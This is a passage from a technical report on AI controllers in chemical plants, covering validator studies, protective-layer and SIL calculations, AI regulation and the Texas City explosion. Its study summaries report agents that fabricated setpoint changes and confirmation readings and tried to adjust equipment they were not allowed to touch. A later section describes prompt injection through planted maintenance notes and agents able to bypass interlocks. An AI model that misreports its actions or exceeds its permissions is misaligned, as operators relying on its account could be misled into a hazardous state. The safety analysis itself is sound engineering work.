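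The models were much better than the scripted supervisor at identifying causes. At high effort, Sonnet's final diagnosis was right in 67% of runs, compared with 8% for the supervisor. This could help an operator, even though it prevented no extra trips here. In the runs where pressure was the danger, Sonnet also kept pressure slightly further below the limit than full conventional control did, with an average peak of 2,774 kPa instead of 2,797 kPa, by feeding the reactor about 19% less.

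A controller can avoid trips and still control the plant poorly. Over 192 harder runs, the scripted supervisor avoided a trip in 191 and full conventional control avoided one in 189, but the scripted supervisor spent about eleven times as many simulation steps outside the operating constraints. This test did not include the language models.

The format of the data also mattered. At first, the summary sent to Sonnet listed product targets next to the measurements without calculating the difference, and in one scenario Sonnet took no action while the product was 13.6 percentage points off target. Once the summary included the difference, the error fell to 0.2 points. A validator that only checks proposals cannot make up for a summary that leaves out a sign of danger, because the agent may propose nothing.

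### What perfect prediction missed

The validator started from the exact state of the plant and used a perfect model that included future disturbances. Three of the 156 runs with language models still ended in a trip, each because of the liquid level in the stripper.

In the low-effort run that ended in a trip, Sonnet misdiagnosed a change in the feed composition as a sticking valve. It changed four level setpoints before switching on the composition control that would have helped, and the stripper overfilled. GLM-5.2 caused another trip by responding to a disturbance that would have settled on its own. Its five actions set off large swings in the liquid levels, and the stripper level fell too low seven hours after the last action. In a third run, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the disturbance correctly, but half an hour later it wrongly changed its diagnosis to a feed loss. Its later setpoint changes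 overfilled the stripper.

Every action that reached the plant had passed the validator. Each was acceptable on its own for six hours, but their combined effect on the liquid levels took longer to develop. Unlike a predictive safety filter, the validator did not require that the plant could stay safe after the six hours ended.

It is also unclear how much the validator contributed. When Alhazmi switched it off, Sonnet at high effort still completed all 39 runs. In 468 decisions with the validator on, the six-hour simulation had never rejected a proposal from Sonnet at this setting. One likely reason is that Sonnet could test actions on the same simulator before proposing them. In a real plant, an error in a shared simulator could mislead both the agent and the validator.

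Across the four language-model configurations, the agent intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action, even though it was told to show restraint and had a perfect six-hour forecast. Only one of those runs ended in a trip. Alhazmi recommends blocking actions whenever the forecast without them stays within the limits. In a small trial with DeepSeek using a cautious version of this rule, the system ran the plant only 41% of the time and left the rest to an operator.

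### Slow drift and limits without a margin

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, found a similar weakness on a simulated distillation column. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose new purity targets every five minutes. A validator simulated each proposal for 30 minutes and checked nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and valves. If a proposal failed, the column kept the last target that had passed.

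At one operating point, the agent without the validator stopped aiming for the specification in 6 of 10 runs after the feed increased. It used the column's drifting purity as its new target, so the target moved further from the specification with each decision. With the validator on, the same drift began, because the validator accepted early steps that each looked harmless for the next 30 minutes. It began to block proposals only near the purity limit. By then the last accepted target had drifted too, and in one run the validator rejected the agent's attempt to return to the specification because the simulation predicted an impossible negative flow.

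The validator still reduced the error in the worst runs from 11.5 to 0.77 on the study's scale. A one-line change to the agent's instructions prevented the drift in all ten runs.

In 534 of the validator's 590 interventions, the required purity was exactly equal to a safety limit, so the smallest overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first decision because the validator rejected the specification itself and had no earlier target to fall back on. A pressure or temperature setpoint likewise needs a gap below its limit, or the validator will block normal operation.

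The agent was better than linear predictive control at bringing the column to its target from a distant starting point, and in the worst cases its error was about 35% as large. It was worse than predictive control at holding the column steady against disturbances, with about ten times the error. Rosenthal therefore recommends predictive control for routine regulation and a language model only when the plant needs new targets.

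### Live runs on a climate chamber

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents change setpoints on real equipment at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The equipment dries, heats and cools the air in a test chamber. In each of 14 runs, the agent had to raise either the dew point or the temperature into a target band, and it succeeded in 12. The two failures were temperature runs that began with the chamber unusually warm.

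A separate program checked every command. It allowed one setpoint per run, limited the setpoint's range and how much and how often it could change, and checked whether a person had recently made a change.

The program refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for a setpoint the agent was not allowed to change in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one exceeded the limit on a single step. The agents had not been told which setpoint they could use or what its limits were, so the refusals partly reflect trial and error. But the refusals also show that an agent will try to adjust other equipment if it seems relevant to the goal.

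The agents controlled the plant more reliably than they reported on it. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes that never happened. One agent sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes and made up confirmation readings for four of them. Twice it found that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant. Joo and Kim recommend using the checking program's log as the record of what happened. On a chemical reactor, an operator who relied on the agent's account could believe that the cooling had increased when it had not.

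## Protective systems that do not depend on the learned controller

Filters, structured controllers and validators are meant to keep bad commands from reaching the plant, but each can let one through if its model or measurements are wrong. Chemical plants therefore also rely on trips and relief devices, which respond to the pressure or temperature itself. A high-temperature trip works the same way whether the bad command came from a neural network, a PID loop or an operator.

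At Yokkaichi, ENEOS relied on protective systems independent of the AI so that the AI was never the only barrier. The protection these systems give depends on how often they fail and how often the controller's actions trigger them, and engineers have a standard method for quantifying both.

### What makes a protective layer independent

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Its basic unit is the safety instrumented function, which consists of the sensors, logic and valves that prevent one specified hazard. On the stirred tank, one function might stop the feed and open a quench valve when the temperature reaches a threshold.

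A protective function is independent if the fault that makes it necessary cannot also disable it. A sensor shared by the regulating loop and the trip breaks this condition, as in the earlier example of the pressure sensor that reads low. If a device's failure could upset the control loop and make the trip necessary, the standard lets engineers use that device for both jobs only after an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

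Each function also needs a stated probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when the process needs it. Most of that chance comes from hidden faults. A shut-off valve that has stood open for a year may have seized, and nobody will know until something tells it to close. If such faults occur at a rate of λ per year and technicians test the function every T years, a fault stays hidden for half a test interval on average, so:

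average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

If a valve develops one hidden fault every 50 years (λ = 0.02 per year) and the plant tests it every year, the probability that it fails when needed is 0.01. If the plant tests it only at its four-yearly shutdown, the probability rises to 0.04. The calculated protection therefore holds only if the plant carries out the tests on schedule.

The formula covers random equipment faults but not a threshold set at the wrong temperature or a trip wired to the wrong valve, so the standard also governs how engineers specify, review, test and modify each function.

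### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61511 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) based on the probability that a protective system fails when it is needed. Each level allows one-tenth the failure probability of the level below it. For systems that must act frequently, the standard instead uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
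|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. If the probability of failure is 0.002 for the sensor, 0.0005 for the logic and 0.0075 for the valve, it is about 0.01 for the whole function, which is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. A better logic computer would hardly change that figure, because the valve accounts for three-quarters of it.

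### Layers-of-protection analysis

To decide which level a function needs, engineers often use layers-of-protection analysis. They take one cause and one consequence at a time:

1. Estimate how often the cause occurs.
2. List the layers that could each stop the accident alone, and that depend neither on the cause nor on each other.
3. Multiply the frequency of the cause by every layer's probability of failure.
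4. Compare the result with the highest frequency the company will tolerate. If it is too high, add a layer or improve one.

The table below is for a hypothetical reactor with a trip and a relief valve, each of which fails once in 100 demands. The first column is for a control failure every ten years, and the second is for a learned controller that causes one demand a year.

| | Control failure every 10 years | One demand a year |
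|---|---|---|
| Demands per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Trip fails | × 0.01 | × 0.01 |
| Relief valve fails | × 0.01 | × 0.01 |
| Releases per year | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Average time between releases | 100,000 years | 10,000 years |

The protective equipment is unchanged, but releases are ten times as frequent. A company with 1,000 such reactors would expect a release every ten years instead of every hundred. It could restore the original rate by reducing the trip's failure probability to 0.001, which would usually mean installing duplicate valves and sensors.

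The ten-year figure is close to the best that IEC 61511 allows engineers to assume for an ordinary control system, which is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Even that rate needs evidence if the controller is learned. Supporting a rate of one demand in ten years at 95% confidence takes about 30 years of operation without a single demand, far more than the four years at Yokkaichi. Thirty identical units could accumulate 30 years of operation in one year, but this would be enough only if they met the full range of conditions that one unit would meet in 30 years.

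A safety filter that runs on the policy's computer and uses the policy's sensors can fail along with the policy, so it gets no credit as a separate layer of protection. A filter on separate equipment could count, but if that equipment is part of the basic control system, the standard limits the credit to a tenfold risk reduction. The PID loops call for the same caution when they share a field controller with the policy, because one fault could disable both.

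### Why the calculation changes above one demand a year

Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure assumes that demands are rare compared with tests, so that a test usually finds a hidden fault before a demand occurs. IEC 61511 sets the limit at one demand a year. Above that rate, the next demand is likely to arrive before the next annual test.

For a trip with fault rate λ, D demands a year at random times and a test every T years, the expected number of failed demands a year is:

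λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

This assumes that the plant repairs the trip as soon as a demand reveals the fault. With λ = 0.02 and an annual test, it compares with the simple multiplication as follows:

| Demands per year | Simple multiplication | Fuller formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.020 |

With 100 demands a year, the simple method predicts one failed demand every year, which is impossible for a trip that breaks only once in 50 years. The actual rate of failed demands levels off at the trip's fault rate, because a demand almost always exposes a hidden fault before a technician finds it. At that point annual tests provide hardly any protection, so the standard rates the trip by its failures per hour instead. The trip's rate of 0.02 faults a year is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is SIL 1.

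Frequent demands are still a problem despite the levelling-off. At ten demands a year, with the same relief valve, the reactor would have a release about once every 5,500 years, roughly 18 times as often as in the original case. Every trip also leads to a restart, and startup and shutdown are among the riskier plant operations.

### The argument from independence

These figures support letting a learned controller run a hazardous process. The controller does not operate the trip or the relief valve, so a bad decision can reduce production but cannot cause a release unless both devices also fail.

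A calculated rate of one release in 10,000 years is not zero, so it does not show that the controller's errors can never cause a release. It supports the weaker claim that those errors lead to releases no more often than calculated. Even that claim holds only if the protective system shares nothing with the controller, covers every hazard the controller can create, has working valves, acts fast enough, and has to act as rarely as the engineers assumed.

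### Shared equipment and shared mistakes

In real plants, the control system and the trip share more than the drawings suggest. They may use the same instrument air or power supply. Their pressure sensors may be separate but connect to the vessel through the same pipe, so one blockage can affect both. One technician may also miscalibrate both sensors on the same afternoon.

Suppose one in ten of the control failures in the first column comes from a sensor that the trip also uses. These failures happen 0.01 times a year, and the trip fails every time, so only the relief valve is left. They therefore cause 0.01 × 1 × 0.01 releases a year, or one in 10,000 years. Sharing the sensor multiplies the total risk of a release by about eleven.

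Engineers can find most connections between the controller and the protective system by tracing every cable and pipe, and can replace a shared sensor with two of different types. With a language-model agent, they also have to trace its permissions. An agent that can reach the engineering workstation might be able to change a trip threshold or bypass an interlock, and separate hardware would not prevent that. OperAItor's simulated plant removed the agent's access to those commands. A real plant should do the same with physical locks or one-way network links, not with instructions in a prompt.

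It is harder to make protective systems independent of the chemical knowledge used to build the controller. A reaction that the chemists don't know about, like the second one at T2 Laboratories, will be missing from both the simulator used to train the policy and the calculation used to size the relief valve. Calorimeter tests on the actual ingredients are the best available check because they don't rely on a model.

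### Hazards that nobody listed

Engineers choose trips after a hazard study, in which a team asks what would happen if each flow, temperature or pressure in the plant went too high or too low. These studies usually consider one failure at a time, but a learned controller can move several setpoints together, in combinations that no operator would try.

The learned controller can also create a hazard slowly, before a high-temperature trip would activate. If it overcools a stirred tank, unreacted A builds up, and once the tank warms back up to 350 K, even full cooling may not stop it from overheating.

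Engineers can assume the policy will issue the worst commands within its permitted range and check whether the trips and relief valve would still keep the plant within its limits, so they don't have to predict what the policy will do. A high-temperature trip responds to overheating from any cause, so existing trips will catch many unusual combinations of commands. For those they miss, engineers can add a protective function, such as one that stops the feed when the tank gets too cold, or remove the policy's control of the relevant valve.

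This is a good answer for a controller with two valves, which has only four combinations of fully open and fully closed. The crude unit at Kawasaki has 13 valves and 8,192 such combinations, not counting intermediate positions or the order of the moves. Simulation can search these combinations, but only for hazards that the simulator models.

### Valves that do not move

A trip works only if its final valve works, and even a correct command can fail at the valve, as happened at Louisville and in OperAItor's simulations.

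The calculated probability of failure on demand already allows for stuck valves, but it depends heavily on maintenance. Technicians can move a valve part of the way during production to check that it has not seized, although this can't prove that the valve will close tightly.

Engineers can also fit a second shut-off valve. If two valves with the earlier fault rate failed independently, the chance of both being stuck would be about 0.00013, which is 75 times lower than with one valve. But dirt or a bad batch of seals can jam both. If 10% of faults affect both valves, the probability is about 0.0011, only nine times lower than with one valve. A plant that needs a lower probability has to use different kinds of protection as well as more valves.

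### Enough time to act

A trip takes effect only after the sensor, logic and actuator have responded. Suppose the stirred tank is steady at 350 K with 0.5 mol/L of A when the policy abruptly raises the coolant temperature from 300 to 320 K. In the model, the tank reaches 355 K after about 5 seconds, 358 K after about 8 and, without full cooling, 370 K after about 13. Full cooling can keep the tank below 370 K only if it starts by the time the tank reaches roughly 358 K.

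A trip at 355 K would therefore have two or three seconds to get the coldest coolant into the jacket. A temperature sensor in a protective metal sleeve can take longer than that to register the change. The earlier rate limit of 2 K per step delays the point of no return from about 8 seconds to 21, but most of the extra time comes before the tank reaches 355 K, so the trip gains only about a second.

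In most reactors, a trip has more time to work than it does in the textbook tank. Engineers can also choose a stronger final action than full cooling, such as dumping the contents, and a mechanical stop on the hot-coolant valve could prevent the dangerous command from taking full effect. If no available action is fast enough, the independence argument fails for that process, even if the protective system has a low probability of failure on demand.

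### How often the controller causes a demand

The demand rate is the only number in the calculation that comes directly from the learned controller, and whether the controller raises or lowers it is disputed. Optimisers may raise it by pushing towards limits, where production is often highest. In the batch studies, policies trained without backoffs often broke their limits. Steadier control may lower the demand rate, because the temperature varies less and rarely reaches the trip point.

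Both can be true of the same controller. If the temperature varies around its target in a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the trip is m degrees above the target, the frequency of crossing the trip threshold is proportional to:

e^(−m² / 2s²)

Suppose a new controller halves s, the standard deviation of the temperature, from 2 K to 1 K. If the target stays 10 K below the trip, routine fluctuations will practically never cause a demand. If the plant moves the target to 5 K below the trip, demands are as frequent as they were with the old controller. Moving it one degree closer, to 4 K below, makes them 90 times as frequent.

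Steadiness is therefore a good reply only if the company fixes the margin and prevents the optimiser from reducing it. The formula also leaves out a policy's mistakes in unfamiliar states, which don't follow a bell curve and tend to repeat. A fixed policy that makes a bad decision in a particular state will make it again whenever that state returns, perhaps on the restart after the trip. An average of one demand a year could therefore mean ten in one week and none for the rest of the decade, and the same undiscovered fault in the trip could affect all ten.

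IEC 61511 requires plants to compare the actual number of demands on a protective system with the number assumed in the analysis. If the analysis assumed one demand every ten years, there is about a 10% chance of at least one in the first year, but only a 0.5% chance of two or more. A second demand in that year is therefore good reason to take the learned controller out of service. After any trip, the plant should also keep the controller switched off until someone has found the cause.

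### What the standards say about AI

The main guidance on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), a technical report that gives advice but sets no requirements. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the identical Indian edition from the Bureau of Indian Standards, notes that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

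The report classifies AI by how close it comes to a safety function. The plant examples in this table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make its decisions | A network that decides when to trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot make its decisions | A network that diagnoses a trip's sensors |
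| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool that helps engineers write trip logic |
| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller whose errors cause trips |
| D | Outside it and separated well enough to have no effect | A document search tool with no link to the controls |

Level C matters most here because the report's example of it, an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, describes almost any learned controller on a hazardous process. Giving the safety system separate sensors and valves is not enough to put such a controller in level D, because the controller still determines how often the safety system has to act.

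A second scale rates AI technology by how well existing methods can establish that it has the properties it needs. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods are known. Deep-learning models are likely to be Class II or III. In the report's example scheme, there is no known way to reduce risk sufficiently for a Class III controller at level C. Levels A to C also cover only AI that has finished learning before use, which would exclude a policy that keeps training on the plant.

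For systems that do use AI, the report describes several arrangements, including a backup controller built without AI and a supervisor that restricts the AI to safe actions. It warns that simple output limits can be so tight that they cancel the AI's benefit, and suggests barrier functions as an alternative for processes that respond slowly to commands.

A successor that sets requirements, TS 22440, is being developed. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* entry lists Part 1, the requirements, as a project to be used with existing functional-safety standards. It will cover AI within safety functions as well as conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, as at a plant with a learned controller and an ordinary trip. The register entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, the examples of application, shows a committee draft, a stage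 still some way from publication, with a comment period that closed in April 2026.

For now, anyone who puts AI inside a safety trip has to justify it. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the automation company Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that people would now ask why an engineer had taken that risk. Kindermann adds that engineers may one day have to explain why they did not use AI, if it would have prevented an accident.

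### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some safety components. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component, which now covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property and components whose failure endangers people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation or automation does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

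According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, an AI system must meet two conditions to be classed as high-risk on the basis of EU product laws. It must be a product covered by the listed laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. The Commission's examples of safety functions include AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown.

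AI inside a trip on pressure equipment is therefore a fairly clear case, provided the equipment needs outside assessment, but a policy that sets coolant temperatures to save energy is less clear. Its vendor could call it an optimiser and argue that its failure endangers nobody because an independent trip would act. The amended definition does not specify whether to judge the danger with or without the other protective layers, so the legal classification may depend on the same argument and premises. The Commission's example of an AI that times lift doors points towards the stricter reading, because that AI counts as a safety component even if its provider intended only efficient operation.

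Even then, the policy has to be part of a regulated product. A plant that adds a policy to its control system years after certifying the vessel may not have changed a regulated product. The EU's explosion-protection directive could apply in only some cases. It covers control devices that contribute to the safe functioning of equipment, but excludes equipment where the explosion hazard comes exclusively from explosive or unstable chemicals (European Union, 2026).

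The Act's other main route covers critical infrastructure, which Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) lists as digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An ordinary chemical plant therefore falls outside it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, state that they are not binding. *EU AI Regulation Decoded* (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

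None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The July regulation postponed them as follows:

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Machinery is now regulated separately, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. A learned controller installed in 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting them, and plant operators and regulators will have to decide whether retraining counts as a significant change.

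### Changing the controller

Older process-safety law already applies, and for most plants it matters more than the AI Act. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management rule covers sites that hold more than set quantities of hazardous chemicals. Before changing a covered process's technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must document:

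- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts up. In Europe, the Seveso III directive requires sites with large amounts of dangerous substances to have procedures for planning modifications, and to review their safety documents if a modification could significantly affect major-accident hazards.

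Neither law mentions machine learning, but replacing a PID loop with a learned policy is plainly a change to how the process is controlled. Retraining is a less obvious case because the American rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the original design specification. It would be a mistake to treat a retrained network as a replacement in kind just because it has the same inputs, outputs and limits. Two networks with the same specification can behave differently in any state, and the demand rate in the layers-of-protection analysis applies to the network that engineers tested. TR 5469 raises the same concern about continuous learning, which gradually moves a system away from the behaviour its testers approved.

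A language-model agent can change without any action by plant staff, because its supplier may update the underlying model. A plant that uses one needs a contract that fixes the model version, so that each update goes through the same review as a new valve.

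## Unsafe decisions when nobody has broken in

An unsafe decision without intrusion is a command from the authorised controller that moves the plant towards a safety limit although nobody has tampered with the controller's data, software or commands. A trip works the same way whether a bad command came from an attacker or from the plant's own controller, but engineers have to find out which it was because the two need different repairs.

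Read literally, that includes harmless moves, such as warming a cold tank by a few degrees. A move is unsafe when it takes the process out of its safe set or leaves too little margin for the next disturbance, even if a trip then stops the plant and nobody is hurt.

### Attacks, faults, errors and needless trips

In a cyberattack, somebody alters the measurements, the software or the commands. Attacks are hard to distinguish from mistakes when a language-model agent reads maintenance notes. An outsider might plant a sentence in a note to make the agent raise a setpoint, which is an attack called prompt injection. The agent could issue the same command without any tampering if a technician wrote that sentence about a different reactor and the agent misapplied it.

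In an equipment fault, the command is right but the hardware doesn't carry it out, as when the vent valve at Louisville stayed shut. A faulty sensor is a borderline case because the hardware fails first and the controller then gives a wrong command, so it makes sense to record the event as both an equipment fault and an unsafe decision. Replacing the sensor fixes the fault, but the controller will respond the same way to the next bad reading.

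In an operator's error, a person gives the wrong command. On 4 June 2025, somebody at Shell's plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, opened valves by mistake and let flammable gas flow back into a furnace, where it exploded. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) puts the damage at $95 million. The explosion came six minutes after the wrong click, according to *Shell Cracker Blast* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026). An operator who types in a policy's recommendation, as operators did at Yokkaichi for six months, is a borderline case. If the recommendation was wrong, blaming only the operator leaves the policy uncorrected.

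A needless trip stops a plant that was in no danger. It interrupts production but moves the process away from its limits. The risk comes when the plant restarts. Amoco, an American oil company, studied 15 years of its own records and found incidents ten times as likely during start-up as in normal operation, according to CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). A controller that causes many needless trips can therefore make a plant more dangerous.

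### How a controller arrives at a wrong command

The AI's objective may leave out a hazard. An accident at a Mitsui Chemicals plant in Japan in April 2012 shows how this can happen, although a person made the decision there. A fault in the steam supply had led to an emergency shutdown of a reactor containing an unstable peroxide. The interlock correctly switched the reactor to emergency cooling water and fed in nitrogen, which kept the liquid circulating.

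About an hour later, the operator judged that the reactor was cooling too slowly, released the interlock and went back to the ordinary cooling water. That also stopped the nitrogen, so the liquid stopped circulating. The lower part of the reactor, which contained the cooling coil, continued to cool. Higher up, the peroxide began to decompose and give off heat. The operator was watching the temperature near the coil and missed the rise elsewhere. The reactor burst, killing one person and injuring 25, according to Mitsui Chemicals' accident inquiry report, *レゾルシン製造施設 事故調査委員会 報告書* (2013). A policy rewarded for lowering the temperature at a single sensor near the coil could also learn to release the interlock and return to the ordinary cooling water.

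The plant may also be in a condition that the training data did not cover. Start-ups are rare, so operating records contain few of them. A new feedstock can change the right action even when the temperature looks normal. If the stirred tank's feed contained 1.2 mol/L of A instead of 1, holding the tank at 350 K would require coolant at 290 K instead of 300 K. After maintenance, a clean jacket removes more heat than the fouled one did, so a policy adapted to the fouled jacket may overcool the tank and let unreacted A build up.

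An outdated model is harder to notice when the policy and the safety filter share it. If engineers built both from a simulation of a reactor with a clean cooling jacket, both will overestimate the cooling once the jacket fouls. The filter then rarely corrects the policy, which looks like evidence that the policy is good.

A wrong diagnosis can make a reasonable-looking action harmful, as when the agent in OperAItor lowered the level setpoint of a leaking drum. People and agents also tend to fit new readings to the explanation they already have, so they can miss later evidence that it is wrong.

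Finally, the controller may hand the plant back to its operators too late. Engineers often design automation to disengage in conditions it cannot handle, which is when the plant is hardest to run. On a slow column, operators may still have enough time, but they need practice. The policy at Yokkaichi has controlled its two valves for more than four years, and an operator hired in that time may never have adjusted them by hand.

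### A temperature sensor that reads 10 K low

Suppose the stirred tank is steady at 350 K, with 0.5 mol/L of A and coolant at 300 K, when its temperature sensor starts reading 10 K low. The policy now receives a reading of 340 K. If it responds like the proportional loop described earlier, raising the coolant temperature by 2 K for each kelvin the tank appears to be below 350 K, it proposes coolant at 320 K.

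The safety filter uses the barrier that includes concentration, h = 370 − T − 30c. Its concentration reading is correct, but its temperature reading comes from the same faulty sensor. The sensor reads 340 K, so the filter lowers the commanded coolant temperature to 314.7 K, the highest value it allows at that reading. The true temperature is 350 K, at which the same rule allows at most 302.4 K, so the coolant is still about 12 K too warm after the filter intervenes.

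The next table follows the model with a control step every six seconds. It assumes no rate limit; adding one would slow the rise. The last column gives the limit the filter would have applied if it had received the true temperature.

| Time | True temperature | Sensor reading | Coolant sent to the tank | Warmest coolant allowed at the true temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 350 K | 340 K | 314.7 K | 302.4 K |
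| 6 s | 354 K | 344 K | 312 K | 293 K |
| 12 s | 360 K | 350 K | 300 K | Below 280 K, plant cannot supply it |
| 18 s | Just under 370 K | Just under 360 K | 281 K | Below 280 K, plant cannot supply it |

After 12 seconds, the screen shows the tank exactly on target, but it is actually at 360 K and heating at about 60 K/min. It passes the 370 K limit just after 18 seconds and, if nothing else intervenes, peaks at about 430 K.

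The other layers respond as follows:

- **The coolant loop** receives a setpoint from the policy, by way of the filter, and has its own sensor in the coolant. It brings the coolant to the setpoint and shows no error.
- **The alarm** is set at 353 K and uses the faulty sensor. It sounds after about 15 seconds, when the tank is really at 363 K. The operator has less than four seconds before the tank reaches its limit.
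- **The trip** is set at 355 K and has its own sensor. The tank reaches 355 K after about seven seconds, and the trip orders full cooling. This works if the coldest coolant reaches the jacket within about three seconds.
- **The relief valve** responds to pressure and needs no temperature reading. If the pressure comes only from vapour, the valve opens at its set pressure and the boiling liquid carries away heat. This may save the vessel if engineers sized the valve for such a fast reaction, but it does not guarantee that the tank stays below 370 K.

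If the trip shares the faulty sensor, it acts only when the tank actually reaches 365 K, after about 16 seconds. The tank would then be heating at about 60 K/min, even with the coolant at its 280 K minimum, and would pass its limit. The relief valve would be the only layer of protection left that does not depend on the bad reading.

A PID loop using the same sensor would make the same mistake, so learning is not the cause. A learned policy with more measurements could do better if its training included faulty sensors, but it could also do worse, so engineers would have to test it with faulty readings.

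A program that compares each reading with the model's prediction would expose this fault early and could stop the policy after one control step. A real tank cannot cool by 10 K instantly. Over the next six seconds, a tank truly at 340 K with coolant at 314.7 K would warm by about 0.7 K, but the reading rises by 3.9 K.

Slow drift is harder to catch. Suppose the sensor reads low by another fraction of a degree each week while the policy keeps the reading at 350 K. The true temperature rises by the same amount, and once the error reaches 20 K, the tank is at its limit of 370 K. Holding it there takes coolant at 300 K, the same as in normal operation, because the hotter tank has used up more of its A. The concentration of A has fallen from 0.5 to 0.21 mol/L, which an engineer might welcome because 79% of the feed now reacts instead of 50%. A trip with its own accurate sensor would have acted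 when the true temperature reached 355 K.

### Does a secure plant have a safe controller?

Security monitoring looks for signs that someone has interfered. It can check that a command came from the right computer, under the right account, over an approved connection, and that nobody altered it on the way. It can also check that the software matches the approved version and that the commanded value is within its permitted range. A command to set the coolant temperature to 314.7 K passes all these checks. The authorised policy generated it, the authorised filter adjusted it, and the value is between 280 and 320 K.

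The sensor's message also passes. A digital signature on a reading of 340 K proves only that the sensor sent that reading, and the tank may be at a different temperature. Software that looks for unusual patterns might notice the sudden jump but would probably miss the slow drift, in which the readings and the coolant temperature both look normal. To find that fault, somebody has to compare the reading with a second thermometer, a heat balance or the concentration.

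A secure plant can still have an unsafe controller. Security establishes only that the authorised controller gave the command and received the sensor's actual output. The reading could still be wrong, the controller's objective could omit a hazard, or its policy could be unable to handle the present conditions.

Any argument that a plant is safe must still cover security. An intruder who can change a trip threshold can invalidate all the calculations in a layers-of-protection analysis, and without trustworthy records nobody could tell a bad decision from an attack. A plant needs separate evidence of security and of safety.

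### Texas City, 23 March 2005

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180, with no intruder or AI involved. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) traced it to a distillation tower that operators overfilled during a start-up while their main instrument showed the level falling.

The tower was 52 m tall and separated light from heavy hydrocarbons. The start-up procedure called for a level reading of 50%, with a control valve sending liquid from the bottom of the tower to storage. Operators usually kept the level higher, because it tended to drop during start-up and losing the flow from the bottom could damage the furnace. This time, after a hurried exchange, the control room operator also understood that the heavy product should not go to storage, and closed the valve. Pumps then fed liquid into the tower for more than three hours while almost none left.

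The level transmitter covered only a 1.5 m span near the bottom of the tower. It measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a suspended body called a displacer. Once liquid covered the displacer, the reading depended only on the liquid's density. Technicians had calibrated the instrument for a liquid 0.8 times as dense as water. As the tower warmed, the liquid became less dense, so the reading fell even though the level was rising. By the time the tower overflowed, the liquid at its base was only about 0.55 times as dense as water, and the transmitter read 78%.

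| Time | Level shown | Height this represented | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 am | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 am | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 pm | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 pm | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process. The sheet was in an engineer's office, and the technicians who calibrated the transmitter did not normally receive it. The transmitter was working, but its calibration was based on outdated information about the liquid.

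Other instruments could have corrected the impression. One high-level alarm had sounded at 3:09 am and remained active, but operators expected it because they routinely filled the tower past that point. A backup alarm never sounded. The glass gauge on the side of the tower had been too dirty to read for years. Leaking isolation valves had hampered repairs to the transmitter, the gauge and the backup alarm, so one maintenance problem affected three instruments that were meant to back each other up. The day before the start-up, a supervisor told technicians to stop testing the critical alarms because there was no time, then signed off the tests as complete.

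The flow readings also showed that the tower was filling up. At 10:10 am, the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving. The second figure was wrong, since probably nothing was leaving. But even if both readings had been right, the tower would have gained about 2,000 barrels of liquid in three hours, enough to fill 28 m of it. The control system did not calculate this, and it showed the two flows on separate screens.

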